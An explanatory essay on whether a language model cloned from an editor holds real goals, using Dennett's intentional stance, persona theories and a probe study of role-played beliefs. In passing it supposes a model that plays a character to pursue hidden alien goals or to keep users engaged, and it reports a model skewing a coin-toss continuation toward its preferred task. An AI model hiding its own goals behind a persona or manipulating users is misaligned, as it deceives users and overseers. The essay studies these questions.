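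However, the character may be a stock editor rather than the real one, especially if the model has little information about that person. In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, the blogger guive describes prompting a model with 300 words about a fictional woman who was half French. Playing her, the model replied to the first message by talking about wine and cheese. When the prompt contained the full text of the story she came from, the model could respond as she would in situations very different from those in the story.

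Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a system's goals belong to its character. The language model might be like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other extreme, it might have alien goals and play the character to achieve them. A simple mechanism might also choose among characters in a way that keeps users engaged, even if no character has that aim. Or another humanlike character might play the part and distort it, like an actor playing Hamlet who adds lines calling for higher pay for actors.

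In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message, rather than reply to it, at the point where the user was about to report the result of a coin toss. Heads meant that the assistant would solve a probability problem, one of its preferred tasks, and tails meant that it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It also favored the preferred task across 50 versions of the experiment, whereas the pretrained model it was built from usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

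The assistant's preferences therefore seem to have affected text that the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing, which counts against the idea that the model is a neutral simulator. But the researchers also found that trained models avoid some extremely harmful content in any kind of text, so the model may only have been avoiding such content here. The researchers don't think the result settles much. A version of the experiment for the newspaper could use harmless outcomes, such as a reporter tossing a coin to decide whether to file a balanced story or a slanted one.

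### A goal as a pattern in behavior

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a strategy for predicting behavior called the intentional stance. An observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that anything whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. On this dispositional account, a clone has a desire for neutrality if it acts as an observer would predict from that desire across enough new situations. Generalizing well is then what having the goal consists of, rather than just evidence of it.

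On this account, attributing a goal to something must help us predict what it does. Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly wants to stay at the center of the civilized world, and does stay there. The supposed desire doesn't help us predict anything, because we already knew the lectern wouldn't move. For a similar reason, a model that only deletes adjectives doesn't have the goal of neutrality. We can predict its cuts by assuming that it wants neutrality, but we can predict them just as well by assuming that it deletes adjectives, and then we can also predict that it will leave "failed to comment" alone.

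Dennett's test also places requirements on a system's internals. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently, so there is little reason to say that its internal states are about heat. But a device that could also detect people shivering, shop for fuel and check the weather stripping would be hard to use for anything except heating a room. Similarly, a model that only deletes adjectives would suit a printer who wants to save ink. If it also kept "alleged" and corrected a one-sided choice of quotations, saving ink would be a much less plausible account of its goal.

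Taking the intentional stance means assuming that an agent is rational and has the desires it ought to have. Armstrong and Mindermann say this kind of assumption can't come from behavior. When two interpretations of an agent work about equally well, and better than any others, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which is right. For example, if neutrality and brevity conflicted and a clone chose each half the time, with no pattern, it might have no definite ranking of the two.

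In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) apply Dennett's idea to chatbot characters. They first describe a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. The queen's intolerance helps predict that she will snap at the bard, but she might suddenly become merciful if Roberta wanted to get home early. The minds of the two players explain the game more simply and reliably than four minds would, so the characters don't have minds of their own.

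Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character is different, because we need to attribute beliefs and desires to the character itself to predict the conversation well. They present this view as plausible but don't try to prove the theory behind it. The view would be less plausible if the language model had goals of its own that distorted the character, since the model would then be in Roberta's position. Marks and colleagues don't rule out that possibility.

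Keeling and Street also locate the character's mind in the exchange between the user and the model rather than inside the model. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly ties the interlocutor to a particular conversation thread and describes it as having "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers uses the "quasi-" terms to adopt the interpretive definition without claiming that it captures real belief or desire. Researchers can then discuss whether a clone has a quasi-desire for neutrality without first settling what a desire is.

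### Do models believe what their characters say?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied the internal activity of models playing people with outdated beliefs. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to distinguish 800 true statements from 800 false ones. They then had models play 15 personas, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and used the probe to score false claims that each person would have believed. For Darwin, one such claim was that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". If playing Darwin changed what the model treated as true, the scores for such claims should move toward those for true statements.

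The researchers created the personas by prompting, by fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, and by a longer process called Open Character Training, which includes training on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they trained models to show emergent misalignment. Besides using the probe, they had each model assert a false claim and then challenged the model ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."). They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

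| | Shift in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. Elsewhere, the paper gives the 0.12 for character training as the difference between the shift for false claims the person would have believed and the shift for false claims the person would have rejected. The misaligned model's probe score comes from claims that deny or praise historical atrocities. Misaligned models also often defended harmless false claims, so part of their 56% may reflect a general tendency to defend false claims of any kind.

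Fine-tuning made the performance more convincing than a prompt did. A judge model's average rating of how well the answers fit the person's worldview rose from 59 out of 100 with a prompt to 87 after fine-tuning. The probe's results differed much less between the two methods. Playing a persona lowered the probe's scores for false claims in general, but less for those the person would have believed. This difference was 0.86 on the probe's raw scale with a prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models also had the prompt during this test, so fine-tuning itself seems to have added little.

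Several controls tested whether the effects depended on the person. The fine-tuned models defended only 0.5% of the false claims that the person would have rejected, so they weren't just standing by whatever they had said. They also often backed down while staying in character, so dropping the role doesn't fully explain the low rate of 14%.

Another method put facts from a person's life in the prompt, and its controls gave less clear results. On Llama, the gap was 0.88 with the person's own facts, 0.67 with facts from other people's lives and about 0.35 with neutral encyclopedia facts, so much of the effect didn't depend on the particular person. These scores also appear to come from a layer of the network where the probe did no better than chance on text in chat format. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the person's own facts produced a gap.

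Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may detect how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. The probe's scores were somewhat related to behavior. Fine-tuned models defended about 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above average, compared with 7% of those one standard deviation below.

The results are good evidence that a model can imitate someone convincingly with little change in what it treats as true. They are weaker evidence about cloning a real person, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training answers in character. The published example questions for Darwin are about things like memorable smells, so the training may have done little to teach the model his scientific errors. Training on Darwin's own letters might have had a different effect.

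A result about belief is also only indirect evidence about goals. The detective and the thief can agree about where the painting is and still want different things. A clone could pursue the editor's neutrality without believing the editor's wrong totals. Researchers can train a belief probe on statements everyone agrees are true or false, but they have no similar list of goals a model is known to have or lack.

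### A clone that changes with its instructions

Suppose the clone edits for neutrality when its system prompt gives it the role of politics editor, but writes flattering copy when the prompt gives it the role of the minister's press officer. On the role-play account, the goal of neutrality belonged to the editor role, so the clone hasn't lost a goal by switching roles.

On the persona selection account, the new prompt may have brought out a different character. *The Assistant Axis* reports that post-training steers models toward a region of possible personas but "only loosely tethers them to it". The character could also still be the same editor, doing what a new employer asks.

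On the dispositional account, whether the model desires neutrality depends on which system we are trying to predict. If we assume it has that desire, we can predict its behavior well when it has the editor's prompt but badly across all prompts. On Chalmers's view, a conversation with the editor's prompt and one without it would involve separate quasi-agents, and only the first would have a quasi-desire for neutrality.

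A change in behavior doesn't by itself show that the goal was only part of a role. A human editor who became a press officer would also write flattering copy, but might still refuse to imply something false. Researchers could therefore give the press officer's prompt to both the clone and the model it was trained from. If their copy were equally slanted, the clone's neutrality would seem to belong to the editor's role. If the clone's copy were fairer in ways that the training stories never showed, and this held across many roles, the result would favor a lasting character, or a change to the default persona that the Persona Hierarchy Model describes, over a role that ends when the prompt changes. If the clone praised the minister but kept adding details that undermined the praise, it would look more like an actor distorting a role.

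### A clone that never pays for its goal

Suppose another clone describes the editor as wanting neutrality above all, but never gives up anything for neutrality. It leaves a slanted headline alone if fixing it would mean missing the deadline, and it never reads a long report to check whether a summary is fair. A model doesn't get tired, so giving something up here means sacrificing something else the model tends to favor, such as finishing quickly or pleasing the user.

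On the role-play account, the model is playing someone who talks about neutrality, and the part may require only talk. On the persona selection account, the character may be a hypocrite or may care more about deadlines, or the language model may be simulating a committed editor badly. Marks and colleagues similarly distinguish an author who intends a character to make a mistake from one who can't write the character any better. What the clone says counts for least on Dennett's account. If the clone strongly desired neutrality, we would expect it to make sacrifices that it doesn't make, so its desire is weak at most.

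Researchers could tell the clone to read the report and correct the summary. If it couldn't, its earlier failure would reflect a lack of skill. If it did the job well when told to but never on its own, the character would seem to lack the commitment it expresses. The researchers would also need to know what the real editor does. If the editor also always puts the deadline first, the clone has copied the editor's priorities correctly, and the editor's description of them is wrong.

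If the clone started to hold back stories for the sake of fairness, in new situations and under many different prompts, a follower of Dennett would say that it wants neutrality, while someone who prefers the role-play account could say that it plays an unusually consistent character. They might agree about everything the clone would do next, and then no further test of its behavior could settle their disagreement.
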